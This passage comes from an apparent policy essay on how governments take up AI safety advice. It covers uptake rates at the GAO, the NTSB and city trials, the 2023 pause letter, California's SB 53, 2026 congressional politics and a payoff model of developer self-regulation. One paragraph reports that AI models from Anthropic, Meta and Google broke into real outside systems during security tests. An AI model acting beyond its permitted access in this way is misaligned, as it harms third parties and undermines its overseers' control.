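Koonin supports premise 2 with the history of climate agreements. After signing the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements, some governments withdrew, some quietly revised their targets and some let emissions rise. The costs fell immediately on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits were distant and shared with countries that did nothing. His general rule is that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not".

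Developers face similar pressure from the people who finance them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, its largest investor, Microsoft, offered jobs to him and to the employees who threatened to follow him. He was back in charge within five days. Whatever the board's reasons were, its formal power to dismiss him had little effect without the support of investors and staff.

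Whether premise 2 is true depends on what counts as an interest, and the argument works only if "interests" has the same meaning throughout. If the word means money and power, the premise is specific but has exceptions. If it covers everything an actor cares about, including a clear conscience and a good name, the premise is true of almost everyone. But premise 4 then becomes hard to believe, because evidence and public opinion often change what people care about.

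Some officials do seem to act on beliefs about the risk. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing on competition with China that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Politicians also need votes, and Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the November 2026 midterm elections and that her party must deliver them before 2028. Polling makes that mandate less clear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

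The law can force officials to consider advice they would rather avoid. US agencies must generally invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version, but they don't have to agree with them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject, partly to protect the rule in court.

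### Reasons for going ahead

Rivalry with China is the reason American politicians give most readily for not slowing AI development. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, a Republican, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", NPR reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, similarly wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that "Slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century."

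A less obvious form of doubt about the danger is the belief that someone else will handle it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who think the companies have their systems under control and people in the companies who think regulation will fix the problem. Each group can then take the risk seriously and still carry on. Johnson's remarks fit this description. When the heads of the leading developers were asking governments to step in, he told them they could slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

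Benefits also arrive before harms, which favours going ahead. *Just Security* explains this with a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. While a technology is new, a government could control it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control is slow and expensive. The article concludes that the people with the most power to regulate AI "have the least interest in doing so".

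By late 2026 some of these perceived interests were changing. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, approvingly quoted Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who feared that overregulation would "destroy the AI industry". But in October 2026 Guthrie said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A kill switch would burden developers far less than a halt, so his statement is only modest evidence against premise 3. The developers' position is more surprising. Baird (2026) observes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation, yet the leaders of the major developers were calling for a slowdown.

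Voters have also made AI development harder, whatever officials think. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the midterms. Koonin had argued that the public objects to AI's uses and energy demand, not to the country's place at the frontier. But developers need data centres to train models, so a vote about electricity bills can slow development too. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

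### Industry influence and regulatory capture

Advisers compete with companies for officials' attention, and the companies have more money. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. Critics often describe the result as regulatory capture. Under the paper's definition, capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. A legislature that rejects testing without any pressure from companies may be making a mistake, but it doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a legislature that listens to lobbyists and then passes a good law.

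The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971. In his version, established companies seek strict rules that keep new competitors out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared the opposite, that AI companies would secure weak rules or none at all. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. For example, a company can persuade officials that regulation means losing a race with China, or publish its own safety policy, which becomes the starting point for any law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and the funding of academics in ten. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about those details than officials do.

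Most of these experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Their answers were impressions, and the researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead used news coverage of major AI events, and found 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show that companies use these techniques, but are weaker evidence of how often the techniques change a law.

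Tran and colleagues examined public comments more directly. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. Companies cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical material in public comments. It doesn't rule out capture through private meetings and dinners, which leave no comparable record.

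Campaign spending has grown enormously since Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which only four experts considered donations and gifts important. Most of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of such spending as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

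Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms. It argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". But the donors wanted different policies. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on races by 6 November. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million.

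Leading the Future seemed to succeed in June, when Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House. It had spent over $8.1 million against him, while Public First had spent about $15 million backing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

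Election results are a poor measure of this influence, because a threat can work without being carried out. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. A lawmaker who sees a colleague punished may quietly drop a bill, which won't show up in any election result. Wins are also weak evidence of influence. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so many of the candidates they backed would have won anyway. Hashim expects the industry groups' losses to make members of Congress less afraid of them. Premise 4 requires lawmakers' interests to be fixed. If Hashim is right, the money has made advisers' work harder but has not fixed those interests.

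### Crises and policy windows

Stigler's *Do Economists Matter?* (1976) supports premise 4 without assuming that anyone buys influence. It concludes that economists had little detectable effect on their societies. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Stigler thought repeal would have come even if the campaigners whom admirers of free trade credit for it had been much less able, because manufacturers and merchants were gaining power as farming declined. On this view, advisers supply arguments for what the strongest interests already want. The determinacy paradox is an extreme version of the same idea.

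Even if Stigler was right about the direction of policy, advice might still affect its timing and details. The Corn Laws were repealed soon after potato blight struck Ireland, when the case for cheap grain was already familiar. Stigler's explanation, the rise of manufacturing, would hold about as well if repeal had come five years later, but a delay that long could make an AI safety rule come too late.

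Milton Friedman, Stigler's friend and colleague at Chicago, had more faith in ideas. He wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. He saw the economist's job as developing alternatives and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". An adviser who follows this plan relies on a crisis to change people's interests and makes sure that a workable proposal exists when the crisis comes.

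The political scientist John Kingdon described the process in more detail in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He distinguished three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists draft and refine, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change creates an opportunity to get a proposal adopted. People he called policy entrepreneurs then try to join the three streams before the window closes.

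Baird cites the 11 September 2001 attacks as a precedent for a commission on AI. Congress created a single director for the American intelligence agencies in 2004, months after the commission on the attacks recommended one. Earlier studies had proposed something similar for decades. Officials had arguably ignored those proposals, but the idea was ready when the problem became urgent.

By September 2026, industry leaders had issued grim warnings and members of both parties had drafted legislation, but the politics did not favor action. Most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the election, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait for a majority. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. Democrats used the following weeks to publish a wide range of proposals,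 and then won both houses.

The outcome of this window is uncertain. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any law must survive a presidential veto, which favours lighter measures. Even 56 Democratic senators, the number Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, would be 11 short of the two-thirds majority needed to override one.

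A policy window can also help the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may invite regulatory capture, because they know little about the technology and rely on the dominant companies for expertise. Proposals drafted in advance by people outside the industry reduce that dependence.

### A reporting duty and a long halt

Two hypothetical proposals show how much the argument's strength varies. The first would require every frontier developer to send its safety test results to a government office and report any serious incident within 15 days. Ten employees could do the work for perhaps $5 million a year, which is very little for companies worth hundreds of billions. Reporting would not delay any model, so rivalry with China gives little reason to reject the proposal. Officials who doubt the danger could still support it, because the reports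 would show whether they are right. Koonin, who thinks most limits on development are futile, recommends something similar, and California and New York already have transparency requirements for frontier developers.

Premise 1 therefore fails, or nearly fails, for the reporting duty. Industry influence could still mean that the duty is adopted in name only. Developers might decide for themselves what counts as serious, or the office might have no one who can interpret the results. Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater". Developers might also accept a weak national duty in exchange for a ban on stricter state laws.

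Now suppose the adviser recommends that the United States and China forbid the training of any model more capable than today's for ten years. Developers would lose much of the growth that investors have paid for. Each government would have to trust that the other was not training models in secret. People would miss out on medical advances and would never see the disaster that the halt prevented. All the reasons in premise 3 apply fully, and the adviser would have to persuade both governments at once.

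Even here, the argument is not proven. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, who agree on little else, both called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington event in September. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action on "slowing things down". A terrible accident could also change what leaders in both countries believe. *Just Security* notes that governments negotiated the creation of the nuclear inspection agency while the world still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But people giving safety advice cannot arrange such a change and can only hope that it comes in time.

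### Ranking proposals by chance of uptake

If the argument is even partly right, an adviser with limited time should consider both how much good a proposal would do and how likely anyone is to carry it out. A simple method is to multiply the two. The table below uses invented numbers, and its benefit figures are the percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe if governments fully implement the proposal.

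| Proposal | Benefit if implemented | Chance of uptake | Expected benefit | Chance without this adviser | Adviser's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.2 | 60% | 0.12 | 58% | 0.004 |
| Outside testing, with power to block a release | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 15% | 0.05 |
| Ten-year halt to training | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.025 |

Outside testing ranks first, with an expected benefit of 1 × 20% = 0.20 points. The halt would do five times as much good as outside testing but is one-twentieth as likely to succeed. The reporting duty is the most likely to succeed but ranks second because its benefit is small.

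The last column is a better guide to how the adviser should spend the year. It multiplies the benefit by the difference the adviser makes to the chance of uptake. The reporting duty drops to last place because it would probably pass without the adviser's help. An adviser who looks only at the chance of success will drift towards recommending what governments and developers already intend to do.

These estimates are fragile because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of uptake from a 5% one. At 5%, the halt's expected benefit would be 0.25 points, which would move it from last place to first. Partial uptake would also change the estimates, since a 30% chance of a diluted testing rule worth 0.3 points would add 0.09 to the testing proposal's expected benefit. A halt in one country alone could even do harm if, as Koonin argues, slowing Western developers without slowing others would give the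 lead to countries with less accountability.

The chance that governments will adopt a proposal can also change after an event such as a serious accident. Suppose the halt's 1% chance of adoption comes entirely from a 5% chance of a serious accident, after which governments would have a 20% chance of agreeing to it. After the accident, the halt's expected benefit would be 5 × 20% = 1 point, while outside testing would be worth only 0.6 points even if its chance of adoption had risen to 60%. The adviser should therefore spend most of the year on testing but also draft the terms of a halt, including how each country would check the other's compliance.

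## What has become of the advice given so far

Researchers and auditors have measured how often governments take advice in fields other than AI. Their results range from about one recommendation in eight to more than four in five. The reasons for that spread help explain what has happened to advice on AI since 2023.

### City letters and tax reminders

Between 2015 and 2019, 67 departments in 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. In each trial, a department sent some residents a new or reworded message, such as a simpler letter, and compared their response with that of a control group. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues contacted every department in 2021 to ask whether it had used any of the tested versions after the trial. Departments had done so after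 only 27% of the trials.

Departments adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. Experts surveyed by the researchers had expected 47% for the clear successes. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city already sent a message of that kind. Departments kept 14 of 21 changes to an existing letter or email (67%), but only 6 of 52 new messages (12%). Money does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, and they attribute it to inertia. A department that sends a letter every year can easily reuse last year's improved text, while somebody has to remember a new letter and fit it into the year's work.

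The four-premise argument for pessimism explains inaction by what powerful people stand to lose, but hardly anyone loses from a clearer letter. Advice can also fail just because carrying it out is nobody's job, which suggests attaching a proposal to something officials already do. Italy's data protection authority, for example, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, under privacy law that it already enforced, whereas the EU had to write a new law for AI, which took three years to get from first proposal to statute.

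Some officials don't act because they don't know what works. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a national convention. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Since most of the invited mayors stayed away, the invitation raised it by only about four.

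At the session, the mayors learned something useful about a goal they already had, collecting more tax, so both of O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's conditions for worthwhile advice held. In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, municipal officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. About a quarter of participants did not change their estimates after reading the findings they received. The researchers had chosen reminder letters for the mayors' session partly because the letters are cheap and simple, and left open whether information would be enough to get an expensive policy adopted.

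### Auditors, accident investigators and inquiries

Official advisers often do much better. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025. That year it reported that agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations, against a target of 80%. The figure for 2024 was 70%, but GAO then allowed four years for implementation and now allows five, so the extra year may explain some or all of the increase.

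GAO cannot compel agencies to act, but it checks on most recommendations at least once a year and posts their status in a public database. In 2025 it also sent 31 letters to the heads of departments and agencies about the items that most needed their attention. Congress, which no auditor can call to account, has a comparable record. FEDmanager's *GAO* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the 1,150 or more recommendations GAO has made to Congress since 2000 remained unresolved in April 2026. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that Congress and agencies together had fully addressed 72% of its 2,148 recommendations on duplicated programmes and cost savings by March 2026.

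GAO has a target for how many of its recommendations are adopted, which gives it a reason to recommend easy things, so these percentages may overstate its influence. Its advice also differs from most proposals about frontier developers. GAO (2026) reports that agencies have acted on recommendations about AI too, but those concerned how the agencies oversee and manage their own use of it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot order anyone to follow its advice. It closes a recommendation when it judges that the recipient has done enough or never will. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026) lists 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones in 2025, so 88% were acceptable. The rate was between 80% and 83% in every year from 1988 to 2008, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

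A count of closed cases leaves out advice the recipient is still stalling on, and it can hide the harm that follows a refusal. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reviewed 25 years of NTSB recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and found that nearly a quarter had either ended in an unacceptable response or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

Even a disaster with a known cause and a trusted investigator led to quick action on only part of the advice. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The full investigation led to 50 more recommendations in January 2026. Six months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said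 the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps behind the crash (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress*, 2026).

A high score can also reflect modest requests. After an anchor damaged an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation as adopted, although operators don't have to do what the bulletin suggests.

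No permanent body checks whether British governments act on the recommendations of public inquiries. A minister sets up an inquiry after a scandal or disaster, and it reports some years later and then dissolves. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found in *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017) that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to do this work. Without one, there is no British figure comparable to GAO's 77%, and a government can publicly accept a recommendation and then not act on it.

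### Why these rates probably flatter AI advice

| Advice | Cost to the recipient | Follow-up | Measured uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New message for city residents | Very low | None until the researchers asked | 12% |
| Change to an existing city message | Very low | None until the researchers asked | 67% |
| Tax reminder letters in Brazil | Low | One survey after 15 to 24 months | 10 points above a base of 32% |
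| GAO recommendations | Varies; many save money | At least yearly, in public | 77% within five years |
| NTSB recommendations | Varies | Continues until the board closes the case | 88% of those closed as acceptable or unacceptable |

The rows use slightly different measures. A city counted as an adopter if it used any tested version even once, while GAO asks for evidence that an agency has finished the work. Still, the contrast between the cities and the official advisers is too large for definitions alone to explain. GAO and the NTSB address each recommendation to a named body and keep following up. By law the transport secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, so no response, the lowest rung on the ladder of uptake, is not a legal option.

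Most AI advice has none of this support. A think tank that recommends outside testing of new models usually addresses policymakers in general, and has moved on to another project by the time anyone could check whether the advice was followed. GAO can often tell an agency that following its advice will save money, but asking developers to delay a model means asking them to give up revenue to rivals. GAO's five years would also be a very long time in AI. Less than four years have passed since the open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to pause.

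The comparison may be too gloomy in one respect. Hardly anyone votes on the wording of a city's letters, whereas AI has become an election issue, and public attention can overcome inertia. The measured rates are therefore most useful for AI advice that is cheap to follow and attracts little attention, such as a reporting duty with a named office to receive the reports. They are almost no help in predicting whether advice to halt training would be followed.

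### Advice about threats to everyone

A call to halt AI development is better compared with earlier warnings about threats to all of humanity. Nathan Sears found that national rivalry tends to defeat joint action against such threats, and the early history of nuclear weapons fits his finding. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, while the Americans wanted inspections first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

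Other warnings had more effect. In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons, which the United States had already renounced and most generals considered of little use. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, so one of the two main parties adopted the ban in name only. The best example is the warning about chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987, when manufacturers could see substitutes coming, governments agreed to phase out these chemicals, and they then did so.

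The cases with the least rivalry also required the smallest sacrifice, so it is hard to separate the two causes. There have also been too few threats of this size to give a reliable percentage. But the past cases suggest that a halt to AI development would have a better chance if leaders believed the technology was useless to them as a weapon, whereas in 2026 they believe it is useful.

### The pause letter

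The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

No leading developer paused, and no government required a pause. That April, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave something like a reasoned rejection of the letter calling for one. He said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI developer, xAI, within months.

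The signatories also wanted outside audits, a way to track large amounts of computing power, public money for safety research and new authorities to oversee AI, though people tend to forget these requests. Within eight months of the letter, Biden's executive order had imposed reporting requirements and Britain had set up a public institute to test frontier models. Other people were recommending the same things, and officials had already begun work on some of them, so the letter can't be credited with all this. An extreme request may also have made the milder ones look reasonable, but I know of no evidence that would settle whether it did.

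### California's second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill much more demanding than anything in Washington. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller, more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

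That month Newsom also asked three experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on guardrails, and their work led to a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out eight principles in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify", and took no position on any bill. In July Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the experts' advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

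Several of the eight principles, such as balancing benefits against risks, are too general to check. The table compares the more specific ones with the law.

| What the experts advised | What SB 53 requires | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Implemented |
| Publish information on data sources and effects after release | Nothing on data sources, and little on wider effects | Mostly not adopted |
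| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Implemented for those staff |
| Have third parties evaluate models, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; no legal protection | Diluted |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Implemented |
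| Set thresholds that fit the policy's goals, and keep them up to date | Thresholds for computing power and revenue; a state department recommends changes every year | Partly implemented, since changes need a new law |

This is a good result for an expert report, and much of the explanation is the same as for GAO. The governor had asked for the advice and would have looked foolish ignoring it. Incident reports go to an office that already handled emergencies. The measures also cost little for companies of this size, and the fines are small for them too, at no more than $1 million per violation.

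It is harder to say how much the experts changed. Wiener's SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so he did not get those ideas from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report may have mattered mainly because it showed legislators what the governor would be willing to sign. The later bill dropped SB 1047's duty to hold back a dangerous model and its yearly outside audit, leaving less verification than the experts' motto of "trust but verify" suggests.

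### Promises in London and objections in Washington

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms and listed no bill, and more than two years later there was still none. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Nobody in government has rejected the advice. Each step has had its own justification, and developers have released several generations of models in the meantime. Britain does have its testing institute, which needed funding but did not require legislation.

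On 29 September 2026, US senators tried to pass several AI bills by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote if nobody objects. One bill, from the Democrat Mark Warner, would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz blocked it within minutes by objecting. Developers signed the voluntary accord at the White House the same day.

In an objection of this kind, one senator rejects the proposal and gives reasons, but the Senate does not vote, so it is unclear whether 30 or 70 of Warner's colleagues supported him. The bill's sponsors could still try the ordinary route, which takes weeks of floor time and usually 60 votes. Much of the idea was already in operation through the voluntary 30-day access in the June executive order. An adviser who wanted 45 compulsory days could correctly say that the president diluted the proposal and a senator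 rejected it.

### What the summer and the election changed

These bills came after Anthropic disclosed, between July and September, four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

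The incidents led legislators to sponsor a wider range of proposals. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The pause letter's main request had taken three and a half years to appear in a federal bill. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI systems.

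The midterms then gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The change of majority matters most for procedure, because the majority decides which bills get a hearing and floor time. A single objection would no longer be enough to block Warner's bill. The bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and could be vetoed, so Hashim's forecast of a testing law early in 2027 looks optimistic about the timing. By early December, the summer's incidents had changed what politicians proposed much more than what developers had to do.

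### What the famous cases leave out

In all of these cases, governments accepted advice to gather information more readily than advice that would let an outsider delay a release. Developers in California must publish and report. Britain built an institute that tests models, and Washington arranged early access to models from developers willing to give it. The pause, the duty to hold back a dangerous model and the compulsory 45 days all failed or stalled. This supports the pessimists' first premise, that cost matters a lot, but counts against the broad conclusion that governments ignore safety advice altogether.

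But these cases are included here because they are well known, and cases become well known largely through conflict. Suppose advisers make 100 recommendations, and governments adopt 30 of the 60 uncontroversial ones and four of the 40 controversial ones, or 34% overall. If journalists write about 20 of the controversial recommendations, two of which were adopted, and only four of the uncontroversial ones, two of which were adopted, a reader of the news will see that governments adopted four of 24, or 17%.

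The bias can also make advice seem to be followed more often than it is. Many papers on AI policy get no response, and journalists don't report that. Laws that pass also attract attention, which is why this account includes SB 53 but not the many state bills that died in committee. Without a full list of recommendations, nobody can tell which of the two biases is larger.

GAO's method would work for AI policy advice. Someone would have to make a fixed list of recommendations on the day they are published, including the dull ones, and record who each is addressed to. They would then have to check every year for five years whether each had been carried out. For advice published in 2023, the count would be complete in 2028.

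## When it pays a developer to regulate itself

Governments have so far let developers decide on most measures that could delay a release. A developer that cares only about money will join a scheme requiring such measures, and follow its rules, if two conditions hold. The participation condition is that joining leaves the developer at least as well off as staying out. The compliance condition is that following the rules after joining is at least as profitable as breaking them. A scheme that meets only the participation condition may have many members but do little for safety.

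### Rewards, inspections and penalties

Suppose two rival developers each earn 100, and safety checks cost 10. A developer that skips the checks while its rival does them can release its model sooner and take 30 of the rival's earnings. Skipping also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected loss (the damage multiplied by its probability) of 50. The developer bears only 5 of this, through lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders bear the other 45. The table gives one developer's payoff.

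| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 90 | 60 |
| Developer skips | 125 | 95 |

If both developers check, each pays 10 and keeps 90. If only one skips, it gets 100 + 30 − 5 = 125, and the rival that checks gets 100 − 10 − 30 = 60. If both skip, neither takes customers from the other, and each keeps 95. A developer therefore gains 35 by skipping whatever its rival does, since 125 − 90 and 95 − 60 are both 35.

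The developers are also better off if both skip than if both check, so they have no reason to agree on checks even if they trust each other completely. But outsiders lose 90 when both skip, while the developers gain only 10 in total.

Now suppose a government offers a reward R to any developer that joins a scheme and promises to do the checks. If its rival checks, a member that keeps its promise gets 90 + R, while a developer that stays out and skips the checks gets 125. Joining and checking is therefore at least as good as staying out and skipping when R is at least 35. The threshold is the same if the rival skips, because the two payoffs are then 60 + R and 95.

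Some members may take the reward and skip the checks. Suppose an inspector detects a breach with probability p, and a member caught cheating loses the reward R and incurs a penalty F. If its rival is careful, a member that cheats expects 125 + (1 − p)R − pF, while an honest member gets 90 + R. A member does at least as well by being honest if p(R + F) is at least 35, which is the compliance condition.

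With R = 35, p = 0.5 and no penalty, an honest member gets 125, just enough to make joining worthwhile. A member that skips the checks can expect 142.5, so developers would join for the reward and then cheat. To prevent this, the penalty F must also be at least 35. A reward of 70 with no penalty would work too, but the government would have to pay it to every honest member, while a penalty costs it nothing if everyone complies.

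If inspectors miss most breaches, the necessary penalty becomes unrealistically large. With R still at 35, a penalty of about 4 is enough if inspectors catch nine in ten breaches. If they catch one in four, the penalty must be 105, which is more than the developer earns, and if they catch one in ten, it must be 315. A court could order such a fine but might not be able to collect it.

Inspectors can also wrongly penalize members who follow the rules. If they do this to an honest member one time in ten, and p is still 0.5, the smallest reward that satisfies both conditions rises from 35 to about 44, with a penalty of the same size. A harsher penalty would deter more cheats but require a larger reward to attract honest developers.

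### When developers bear more of the loss

If the developer bears 20 of the expected accident loss instead of 5, it gets 110 by skipping checks alone and 80 if both developers skip. Each still gets 90 if both check, so both now do better if both check than if both skip. But each can still gain 20 by skipping, whether its rival checks (110 instead of 90) or skips (80 instead of 60). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both end up worse off if both defect.

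The extra loss lowers the reward needed for joining from 35 to 20, and p(R + F) now has to reach only 20. It also gives the developers a reason to set up a scheme themselves. Each would gain 10 from an agreement that held, so each would pay up to 10 for an inspector who could make it hold.

Skipping the checks gains a developer 40 − L, where L is the loss it bears. If L is below 10, developers prefer that nobody checks. If L is between 10 and 40, they want an agreement but are tempted to break it, and if L is above 40, they do the checks without one. Liability law and insurance can raise L. A credible threat of legislation can make staying out of an agreement less attractive, so developers need less reward for joining.

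The example's other large number is the 30 taken from a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the effects of the contest between developers from those of impatience and harm to others. Without the contest, skipping the checks would gain a developer only 5 in the original example, so a developer that bore 20 of the loss would do the checks without any scheme.

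### A race for a single prize

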